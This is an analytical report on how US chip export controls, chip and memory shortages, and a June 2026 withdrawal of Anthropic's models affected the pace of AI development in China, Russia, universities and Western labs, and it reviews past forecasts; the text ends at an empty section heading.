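By late 2026, American companies had made distillation harder, and the US government had restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. Reuters reported on 26 November that both changes were affecting Chinese developers' plans. Its sources were anonymous, but they gave specific dates.

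Z.ai missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5, which one source blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was a week old at the time of the report, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the original delay. Z.ai has some protection against the rule because it has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips.

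The safeguards also slowed Moonshot's work, according to one of Reuters' sources, and it began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. As long as one strong model is easy to copy from, safeguards at other companies will have limited effect. The chip rule is a bigger threat to Moonshot because the company trains its models on rented chips abroad. It recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The News International reports. It is now looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

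Larger companies also face delays. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent expects its next model to be late. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. The business would then stay a fixed amount of time behind its earlier trend rather than catch up.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. Even if each new flagship were still four months behind the frontier on release, as Kimi K3 was, the longer wait would increase Moonshot's average lag from about seven months to ten. Interim updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both figures, but a flagship trained with less compute would probably be further behind the frontier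 on release.

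## Comparisons of restricted and unrestricted firms, researchers and countries

We can't tell from the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot how those companies would have done with unlimited chips. For this problem, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted one. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction, the difference between their changes is the effect of the restriction.

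Several studies apply this method to Chinese firms under US export controls. Most find that the firms lost business, but their results differ on whether the firms innovated more.

### The 2007 export rule

In June 2007 the United States tightened controls on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The sample covers about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013.

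Relative to the comparison group, the restricted firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

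The restricted firms spent more on research, but this didn't fully make up for the missing imports. Their sales still fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%, leaving them slightly smaller than they would otherwise have been, which is at best a partial recovery.

The evidence for an increase in patents is stronger than the evidence for an increase in research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm to a very similar unrestricted one, they still found an increase in patents, but the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant. The exact percentages are also uncertain because many firms do no research, so the calculation mixes firms that started doing research with firms that expanded it.

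The supplier result relies on records linking suppliers to customers, which begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some suppliers may therefore have won their customers because they had already innovated.

The comparison may also be flawed, because US officials kept products on the list mainly for their military value, and the Chinese government may have been increasing its support for the same technologies anyway.

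### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List names organisations instead of products. US suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed firm, and the government usually refuses.

*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) identified 182 listed firms among about 28,000 Chinese firms that patented regularly between 2006 and 2021, and compared listed firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality using citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing American colleagues damaged research more than losing American goods.

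Firms that supply a restricted sector may gain from the restriction. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found that firms in sanctioned sectors, and firms that depended on those sectors' technology, performed worse after US sanctions. But upstream firms, whose technology the sanctioned sectors used, became more productive and made more high-quality innovations. Cao and colleagues also found a modest increase in patents upstream.

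An earlier draft, *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (2022), measured how often American and Chinese patents cited each other. When the two countries' patents in a field cited each other less, China tended to depend more on American technology two years later. Han, Jiang and Mei attribute this to Chinese firms learning less when they are cut off from the most advanced technology, then falling behind again when new technology arrives. An increase in domestic innovation soon after a restriction may therefore not last.

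The draft also found that firms in sanctioned sectors rose in value, which Han and colleagues thought was probably due to state support. Subsidies are a problem for all of these studies. If the government helps firms because they are on the list, the comparison measures the combined effect of the sanctions and subsidies.

Studies disagree on whether restrictions increase companies' research spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that being put on the Entity List significantly increased both research spending and patent applications at companies traded on China's stock exchanges. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), which covers nearly the same years, found no increase in research spending.

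The effect on firms' size is clearer. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied 149 listed firms with enough financial data between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58% and employment by 33% on average. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years, which looks like a widening lag.

Part of that growth may come from a change in the sample, because only firms listed before 2020 had five years of later data. The sample also leaves out most listed firms, including any that soon stopped reporting or closed. Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency, but a sample of surviving firms would probably produce that result.

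| Study | Restriction | Period | Main effect on restricted firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule | 2000–2013 | Research spending +49%, patents +41%, sales −3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | 2006–2021 | Patents −10% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | 2015–2022 | No rise in research spending |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | 2017–2022 | Patents and research spending up |
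| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%, employment −33% |

Some of the disagreement is probably because the 2007 rule made certain goods harder to buy, while the Entity List marks a firm as a risk to anyone who deals with it. Differences in samples must also matter, since even the Entity List studies reach different results.

These comparisons may understate the damage, because the unrestricted firms can suffer too. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that after a Chinese customer was listed, its American suppliers also became more likely to drop unlisted Chinese customers. If, for example, a listing reduced the listed firm's patents by 15% and its unlisted rivals' by 5%, the comparison would show an effect of only about 10%.

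Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed Chinese firms added new Chinese suppliers, and that the revenue of their existing suppliers outside the United States rose. The affected American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value and found no new customers to replace the Chinese ones within three years. Chinese firms thus replaced suppliers more easily than American suppliers replaced customers, though the new suppliers' products may have been worse.

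None of these studies measures AI capability. A firm can file many patents without building a good model, and DeepSeek became known for its models and open technical reports rather than for patents. Most of the firms studied have nothing to do with AI. A good comparison group is also very hard to find, because the chip controls apply to all of China and so restrict every Chinese AI developer.

### AI software and research papers

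*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studies AI specifically. One of its measures is how often developers copied, or "forked", software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This measure covers the weeks around four US policy events: the August 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

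Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The paper also reports that after October 2022 Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save compute, such as model compression.

Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as associated with US policy and don't claim to have identified a cause. That caution is justified, because they guessed developers' locations from the time of day, counting any copy made up to hour 17 as Chinese. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the paper does too, copies made during most of the European working day or at any time in the morning in New York would be counted as Chinese.

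DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and a popular new Chinese model could have increased copying even if US policy had not changed.

The evidence on research topics has a similar problem because it is based on the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on each topic. If Chinese AI research was growing faster overall, that difference would have increased even if researchers' priorities had stayed the same. The release of ChatGPT, less than two months after the October 2022 controls, also changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on.

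The paper is weak evidence that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open and efficient models. It can't show whether those developers caught up, because the numbers of software copies and papers don't measure how capable the best models are.

### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War provides a better natural experiment on research, though scientists lost access to knowledge rather than equipment. The war split the leading scientific countries into the Allies and the Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers, especially Germany, until 1926.

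*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how severely World War I cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took around 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The share of citations to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to older enemy research didn't fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work and not just refusing to cite it.

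The study compares scientists who had relied on the best research from the other camp with those who had relied on the best research from their own country. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work much more than American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' paper output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists in the more dependent fields also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

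Dependence on the top 1% of foreign papers was at least twice as damaging as dependence on the top 3%. More productive scientists also lost far more output than less productive ones.

Other wartime disruptions to science are unlikely to explain the whole result. The effect remained when Iaria and colleagues allowed for separate changes in each year for every combination of field and camp, such as chemistry among the Allies. It also remained when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. Scientists who depended on foreign research were no more likely to die during the war than other scientists.

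It is much less clear whether scientists later made up for the lost output. The 30% loss is an average over the years after 1914, so it doesn't show whether the loss was permanent or faded. Judging by paper titles, the two camps' research topics started to converge again in the 1920s but didn't return to their pre-war similarity until 1930. That was four years after the boycott officially ended, so the flow of ideas didn't recover as soon as access was restored.

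This is some evidence that, in AI, access to leading research can matter as much as equipment. Chip controls leave published methods available. If leading companies stopped publishing and completely blocked distillation, Chinese developers would be in a position closer to that of the scientists of 1914.

### Russian developers since 2022

Chinese developers are the best-known restricted group partly because they have done well. Russian developers lost access to advanced chips more suddenly and have had much less success.

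The United States and its allies restricted chip exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped its shipments in March. The internet company Yandex already had a stock of chips, and that June it released YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter language model trained on 800 A100s for 65 days. OpenAI had announced the larger GPT-3 two years earlier, so Russia was well behind before the sanctions could have had much effect.

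Some chips have reached Russia since then through other countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. At eight AI chips per server, that is nearly 9,000 chips, with about 0.5% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is in China. Other shipments have probably gone unnoticed, but Russian developers appear to have far fewer chips than Chinese developers.

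In November 2025 the Russian state-controlled bank Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion for each token. DeepSeek had released V3, a model of nearly the same size, 11 months earlier. If the two models were equally capable, Sber was almost a year behind DeepSeek, which was behind the frontier when it released V3. Another Russian bank, T-Bank, built its T-pro 2.0 model by further training one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Chinese models can therefore improve the models available in Russia even if Russian developers' ability to train their own doesn't recover.

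The chip restrictions are only one possible cause of Russia's lag. The Russian government estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept several foreign operations, including a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Russia's economy is about a tenth the size of China's, so its developers have less money and fewer customers.

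Research on Russian firms in general doesn't separate these causes either. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that export bans after 2022 harmed Russian firms, but that work didn't examine innovation. Albertson and colleagues describe mixed findings on the milder sanctions of 2014. Some studies found large losses, while another found that sanctioned firms' revenue and capital rose. Government aid may explain the difference.

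### University researchers with few chips

Universities fell behind companies without any ban, because companies increased their spending on compute much faster. Universities could lose ground even while their own compute grew. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

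*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Two thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, and only about 10% had access to H100s.

The same researchers showed that universities can still train small models. Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. With better settings, four chips could do the same job in 18 days, which is less than half the chip time. But GPT-4 took roughly 12,000 times as much compute as Pythia-1B. At the same speed, those four chips would need nearly 600 years to train it.

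Researchers also moved to industry. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Higher salaries, better data and access to compute all attracted them, so the chip shortage can't explain the whole shift.

Many academics changed what they worked on. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that university teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute and were increasingly using open models from industry. Universities can therefore keep publishing influential papers while falling further behind in their ability to train leading models.

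## Chip shortages and interruptions at Western developers

The leading Western developers have also run short of chips several times since 2020, though no government cut off their supply. None of these shortages clearly slowed progress at the frontier. The best-documented effects are delayed features and limits on users, although some smaller companies fell far behind.

### Four shortages

The shortage of 2020 to 2022 affected almost every kind of chip. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic began, people at home bought more electronics, and chip factories had no spare capacity when the carmakers tried to order again. The shortage affected AI much less. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue grew by 58% in the financial year to January 2022 and by 41% in the next. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using about 67 times the compute it had used for GPT-3, which it published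 in May 2020. There is no well-documented case of the shortage delaying the release of a leading language model in those years.

Nvidia's H100 was in short supply in 2023. Orders surged after ChatGPT's success, and TSMC couldn't keep up with demand for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. The memory was also scarce. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that the company could meet about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and that the shortage would ease in about a year and a half. The shortage eased sooner for H100 buyers, whose wait had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months by February 2024, according to analysts at the bank UBS.

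OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a group of developers in May 2023 that a lack of chips was delaying many of the company's short-term plans, according to notes by Raza Habib, who was there. OpenAI had demonstrated in March that GPT-4 could interpret images, but didn't expect to have enough chips to offer this to everyone until 2024. It began adding the feature to ChatGPT in September 2023. In November it stopped accepting new paying subscribers for about a month.

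A shorter shortage followed in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Altman said the company had run out of chips and would add tens of thousands the following week. Subscribers on the $20 plan began to get the model on 5 March, about a week after those on the $200 plan. In April Altman delayed GPT-5 by a few months and gave capacity as one of three reasons. The others were that OpenAI could make the model better than planned and had found it hard to combine all the features.

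AI developers are a main cause of the memory shortage that began in late 2025. High-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and AI companies have been buying large amounts of both. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) links the shortages of AI chips and memory to the enormous investment in frontier models. The market research company IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in December 2026. The clearest losses so far are outside AI, in phones and PCs, whose shipments IDC expects to fall by about 14% this year.

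### The frontier trend during the shortages

A shortage of training chips takes a long time to affect new models. Nvidia announced full production of the H100 in September 2022, but Meta did not release Llama 3, which it trained on clusters of about 24,000 H100s, until April 2024. OpenAI spent seven months testing and further tuning GPT-4 after its main training. The effects of a shortage would therefore probably appear 12 to 18 months later. However, a shortage of chips for serving users can delay a release immediately.

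Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also finds that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The exact date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI dates it to September 2024 when it fits separate trends to reasoning and other models, and finds that several smoothly accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as a sudden break.

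| Shortage | When new models should show it | Frontier trend in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–22, most chips | Late 2021 to early 2024 | About 8 points a year, very uncertain before 2023 |
| 2023, H100s | Spring 2024 to mid-2025 | About 15 points a year |
| Early 2025, OpenAI's serving capacity | At once | No new record from December to the end of March, then above trend in April |
| 2026, memory | Late 2026 onwards | Above trend in November, but too early to judge |

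Only the first shortage coincided with slow progress. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the index in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points almost a year later. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no later model has led the index for anywhere near as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months, and the median lead since GPT-4's has been about seven weeks.

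But GPT-4 was about three points above the fitted trend when it came out, so some of the flat period was the time its rivals took to catch up. Its score is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval more than nine points wide. OpenAI greatly increased its training compute during the 2020–22 chip shortage, so the shortage is an unlikely cause of the flat period.

The H100 shortage is a more plausible explanation for the flat year, because it reduced OpenAI's capacity to serve users. OpenAI couldn't offer GPT-4's image feature to everyone, so it would have struggled to offer a much bigger model. It was also working on cheaper models, and in November 2023 it released GPT-4 Turbo, which cost a third as much as GPT-4 for reading text and half as much for writing it. But OpenAI was also well ahead of its competitors and had little need to hurry. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

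The effect on training is easier to assess. Most models trained on H100s bought during the shortage came out in 2024 and 2025, when frontier capabilities were improving faster than before. The shortage may have delayed some of these models, but it evidently didn't stop the acceleration.

Individual developers also sped up at different times, which is hard to explain by chip supply, because a common shortage should slow them all at about the same time. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

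METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the later date. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, and their main estimate is that its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, and 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

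The frontier seemed to pause for a while in 2026. No model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 between 9 June and at least 13 August, by which time the fitted trend was two points higher. GPT-6 Astra made up the difference in September with a score of 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), almost exactly on the trend.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, but the change moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average.

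The memory shortage has therefore not visibly slowed the frontier, but most models released in 2026 probably ran on chips whose memory the manufacturers had bought before prices rose. Any effect on training should appear mainly in 2027. Time horizons cannot yet be used to check for a slowdown in the newest frontier models because, according to Metavert, METR's main series had no estimates for them as of October.

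### Why the shortages left so little trace

The supply of AI chips grew faster in 2023 than in any year since. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity that manufacturers added each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Buyers had to wait for H100s because demand grew even faster, so the shortage was not the result of a worldwide supply shock.

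Progress was faster after 2024, even though growth in new capacity had slowed. Chips from the 2023 surge may have helped, since developers would have been training models on them by then. But over periods this short, changes in method, such as the move to reasoning models, seem to matter more than changes in chip supply.

Supply has kept growing during the memory shortage too. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third financial quarters of 2026. Bogaart and colleagues mention signs that worldwide growth is slowing further, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

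The biggest customers got a large share of the scarce chips. The research company Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta each received about 150,000 H100s in 2023, while Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent each received about 50,000. OpenAI used Microsoft's data centres, and Google also had its own chips. The companies most likely to set a new capability record were therefore among the least affected by the shortage.

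Developers can also move chips between research and products. Altman later said that OpenAI borrowed capacity from its researchers and slowed down other features when image generation in ChatGPT became extremely popular in spring 2025. OpenAI had a lot of research capacity to draw on. Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went to research and development.

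In August 2025, by contrast, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models than the ones it offered but lacked the capacity to serve them. The ECI counts only public models, so holding these back would appear as slower progress even if OpenAI's research was on schedule.

Short delays are hard to detect. In June 2025, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model began about 2.8 points below the trend, or a little over two months of progress. GPT-4.5's one-week delay corresponds to about 0.3 points. The model also scored five points lower than o1, which was already available, so releasing it to everyone at once wouldn't have set a new record.

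GPT-5 is a better test because OpenAI postponed it by months and it did set a record. It scored 150.0 when the trend stood at 150.1, so it showed almost no lag behind the trend. However, GPT-5 is one of only 13 models that Epoch AI used to fit the trend, so the line would have been slightly higher if the model had come out earlier. OpenAI also used the extra time to improve it.

### Smaller companies

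Start-ups had more trouble getting H100s, because they couldn't place orders as large as Microsoft's or Meta's. Some investors bought chips for them. In 2023 Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up a cluster of 2,512 H100s for the start-ups they backed.

The following year, larger companies hired teams, including the leaders, from several start-ups that had been training their own models. None of the deals was a conventional acquisition. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, Amazon hired Adept's founders in June, and Google hired Character.AI's in August.

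A chip shortage does not explain these interruptions very well. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with its partners, more than almost any other start-up could get. Adept said that continuing to train its own models would have meant spending much of its effort on raising money. The deals also came after the wait for H100s had fallen. The shortage probably made chips more expensive for these companies, but money seems to have been the main limit.

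Epoch AI's scores allow a rough comparison of Mistral, a start-up, with Meta, one of the largest buyers of H100s. Each company's gap is measured against the frontier, using the same method as for China.

| Company | Model | Release | Gap to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 8 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 16 months |
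| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1 month |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 5 months |

Mistral fell further behind with each of these models. The figures may exaggerate the change, because they compare a large model with two medium-sized ones and leave out Mistral Large 3, from December 2025. Most of the increase in Mistral's lag came after the H100 shortage had ended, so it fits a lasting difference in budgets better than a temporary shortage of chips.

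Meta fell behind the frontier despite having plenty of chips. On the day before it released Muse Spark, its best model in the data was almost 19 months behind. After hiring a new research team, Meta closed most of that gap with this single release. Its access to chips probably made the recovery easier.

New companies could also catch up if they had enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, during the H100 shortage, and the company built a cluster of 100,000 H100s the next year. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, was less than three months behind the frontier.

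### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 a US government order interrupted access to Anthropic's best models, although the company had the chips to run them. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

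The order came on 12 June and the models returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. The interruption stopped people from using the models, but Anthropic kept the trained parameters and could switch the models back on without repeating any work.

The withdrawal doesn't appear in the ECI, because the index dates each model by its release and doesn't track whether it remains available. Claude Fable 5 had set the record on 9 June, three days before the order. Without it, the best public model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than one point lower, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Customers who could switch to OpenAI lost little capability, though they may have had to rebuild software that depended on Anthropic's models.

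Development seems to have continued. Epoch AI's data show that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the day before the two models returned, and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Opus 5 came out 57 days after the previous Opus model. The three gaps before that were 73, 70 and 42 days, so there is no sign that it was late. Anthropic released the next major upgrade to Fable, version 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). There is no public schedule to compare these dates with, so a delay of a week or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

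A longer order that also covered Anthropic's own staff could do much more damage. The rule on foreign nationals might in principle have applied to some employees, but there is no public evidence that it interrupted their work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though METR considers this very uncertain.

If that guess is right and the company now progresses twice as fast as before, losing all AI assistance would slow it to about 1.2 times the old rate. Over six months, it would lose about two and a half months of progress at its current pace. The loss would be smaller if only the newest models were withdrawn, because researchers could go back to the previous ones.

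## Forecasts of slowdowns compared with what happened

Several analysts predicted how limits on chips would affect AI, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed. The most accurate prediction was about the growth of compute. Predictions about Chinese AI were less accurate. Forecasters in 2022 overestimated the effect of the export controls, and in early 2025 others dismissed the controls as ineffective too soon.

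### Growth in training compute

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months (about 11.5-fold growth a year). Lohn and Musser (2022) predicted in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that this trend would break within two to three years, and thought it might already have broken.

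Their main argument was about cost. At 2021 cloud prices, training a model on the trend line would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

The supply of chips was also limited. By the end of 2025, training one model on the trend line would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser's estimate of the number of chips was very rough, but even a tenfold error would have moved the date by only a year. They also doubted that developers could keep spreading a single training run over more chips. One of the largest models of 2021 was already trained on 4,480.

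The trend did break, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The table extends the old trend starting from CSET's figure for May 2020.

| Model | Release | Compute on the old trend (FLOP) | Actual compute (FLOP) | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 18% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2% |
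| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.1% |

This prediction was fairly safe because GPT-3 had already fallen well below the line. Lohn and Musser were much less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on bigger training runs, but the compute used for frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and capability has improved faster since 2024 than before.

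They also suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to products based on GPT-3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months later. CSET's follow-up, *Summary of Scaling AI*, still said that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

Lohn and Musser underestimated how much companies would spend and how many chips engineers could get to work together. xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 chips to train Grok 3, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026. Although growth of 11.5-fold a year was impossible to sustain, fivefold growth was still quite possible.

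### After the October 2022 controls

In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the purpose of the first export controls as "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. His forecast was more limited than that language, as he expected the US government to keep the performance limits constant, so that the chips China could buy would fall further behind the best ones.

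Jim Lewis, also of CSIS, told Reuters that the controls would "set the Chinese back years" (Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules*, 2022). In *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Sheehan (2022) expected a "truly devastating impact" on China's access to advanced chips, and on its ability to make them, over the next one to three years. He expected the effects to still be deep in years four to ten, but thought China would probably find other sources of chipmaking tools, mainly because foreign suppliers would design American parts out of their products. He also warned that China's chip industry might eventually emerge stronger and free of US control.

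None of the three predicted how far Chinese AI models would fall behind, so the claim that the controls would cripple Chinese AI goes beyond their forecasts.

The prediction about access to chips proved wrong almost immediately. The limit covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Chinese customers could keep buying Nvidia's A800 and H800, which exceeded only the first. The Commerce Department noticed the mistake within a month but didn't correct it until October 2023, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).

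Allen had missed this loophole but correctly warned that Chinese companies could buy extra chips for their foreign data centres and smuggle them home, and that the agency enforcing the controls was underfunded.

Forecasts for Chinese chipmaking were more accurate over the long term than the short term. American engineers had to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories, and Sheehan noted that many of the machines need maintenance every couple of days. Allen thought the factories might have to slow or halt production. But SMIC already had the equipment to make 7-nanometre chips, and an interview in The Wire China describes how it kept its factory running and made technical progress. SMIC has since fallen several generations behind TSMC, so "years" was a reasonable estimate for chips. It was too pessimistic for China's AI models, the best of which have stayed only months behind American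 ones.

### After DeepSeek R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some commentators concluded that US export controls on AI chips had failed. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* described the release as "contrary to what export controls promised". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because scarcity forces engineers to be efficient.

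Heim and Huang called such conclusions premature in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*. In their view, serious limits on chips had begun only in October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using data centres built before then. DeepSeek wasn't especially short of chips either. It reportedly had about 50,000 from the H100's generation, roughly 25 times as many as it used for V3's final training run.

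RAND adds that if the government had closed the loophole sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which compute 6.7 times more slowly than H100s. If computing speed were the only limit, pre-training V3 on the same number of chips would then have taken about a year instead of 54 days.

Later events mostly support Heim and Huang. DeepSeek blamed limited training compute for weaknesses in its December 2025 model, and its next major generation took 15 months. Ball (2025) had also judged in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that R1 didn't invalidate the controls.

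Some defenders of the controls also made mistaken forecasts. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new and still cheap to apply. He expected this to end rapidly as training became more expensive. Nearly two years later, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are all still making competitive reasoning models.

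Amodei also thought that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The number of chips would be smaller, since each of the newest ones counts as more than one H100, but smuggling on roughly this scale was evidently possible.

Another forecast erred in the opposite direction, overestimating China's progress. In May 2025, Lennart Heim, one of the two writers who had called the verdict on the controls premature, predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China would "likely match" American model capabilities that year. He thought the lasting US advantage was in total compute. Futurism, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that R1 had already briefly matched the best American model on one popular ranking in February. But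 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek's December model scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was then about eight months old.

### The Blackwell forecast for 2026

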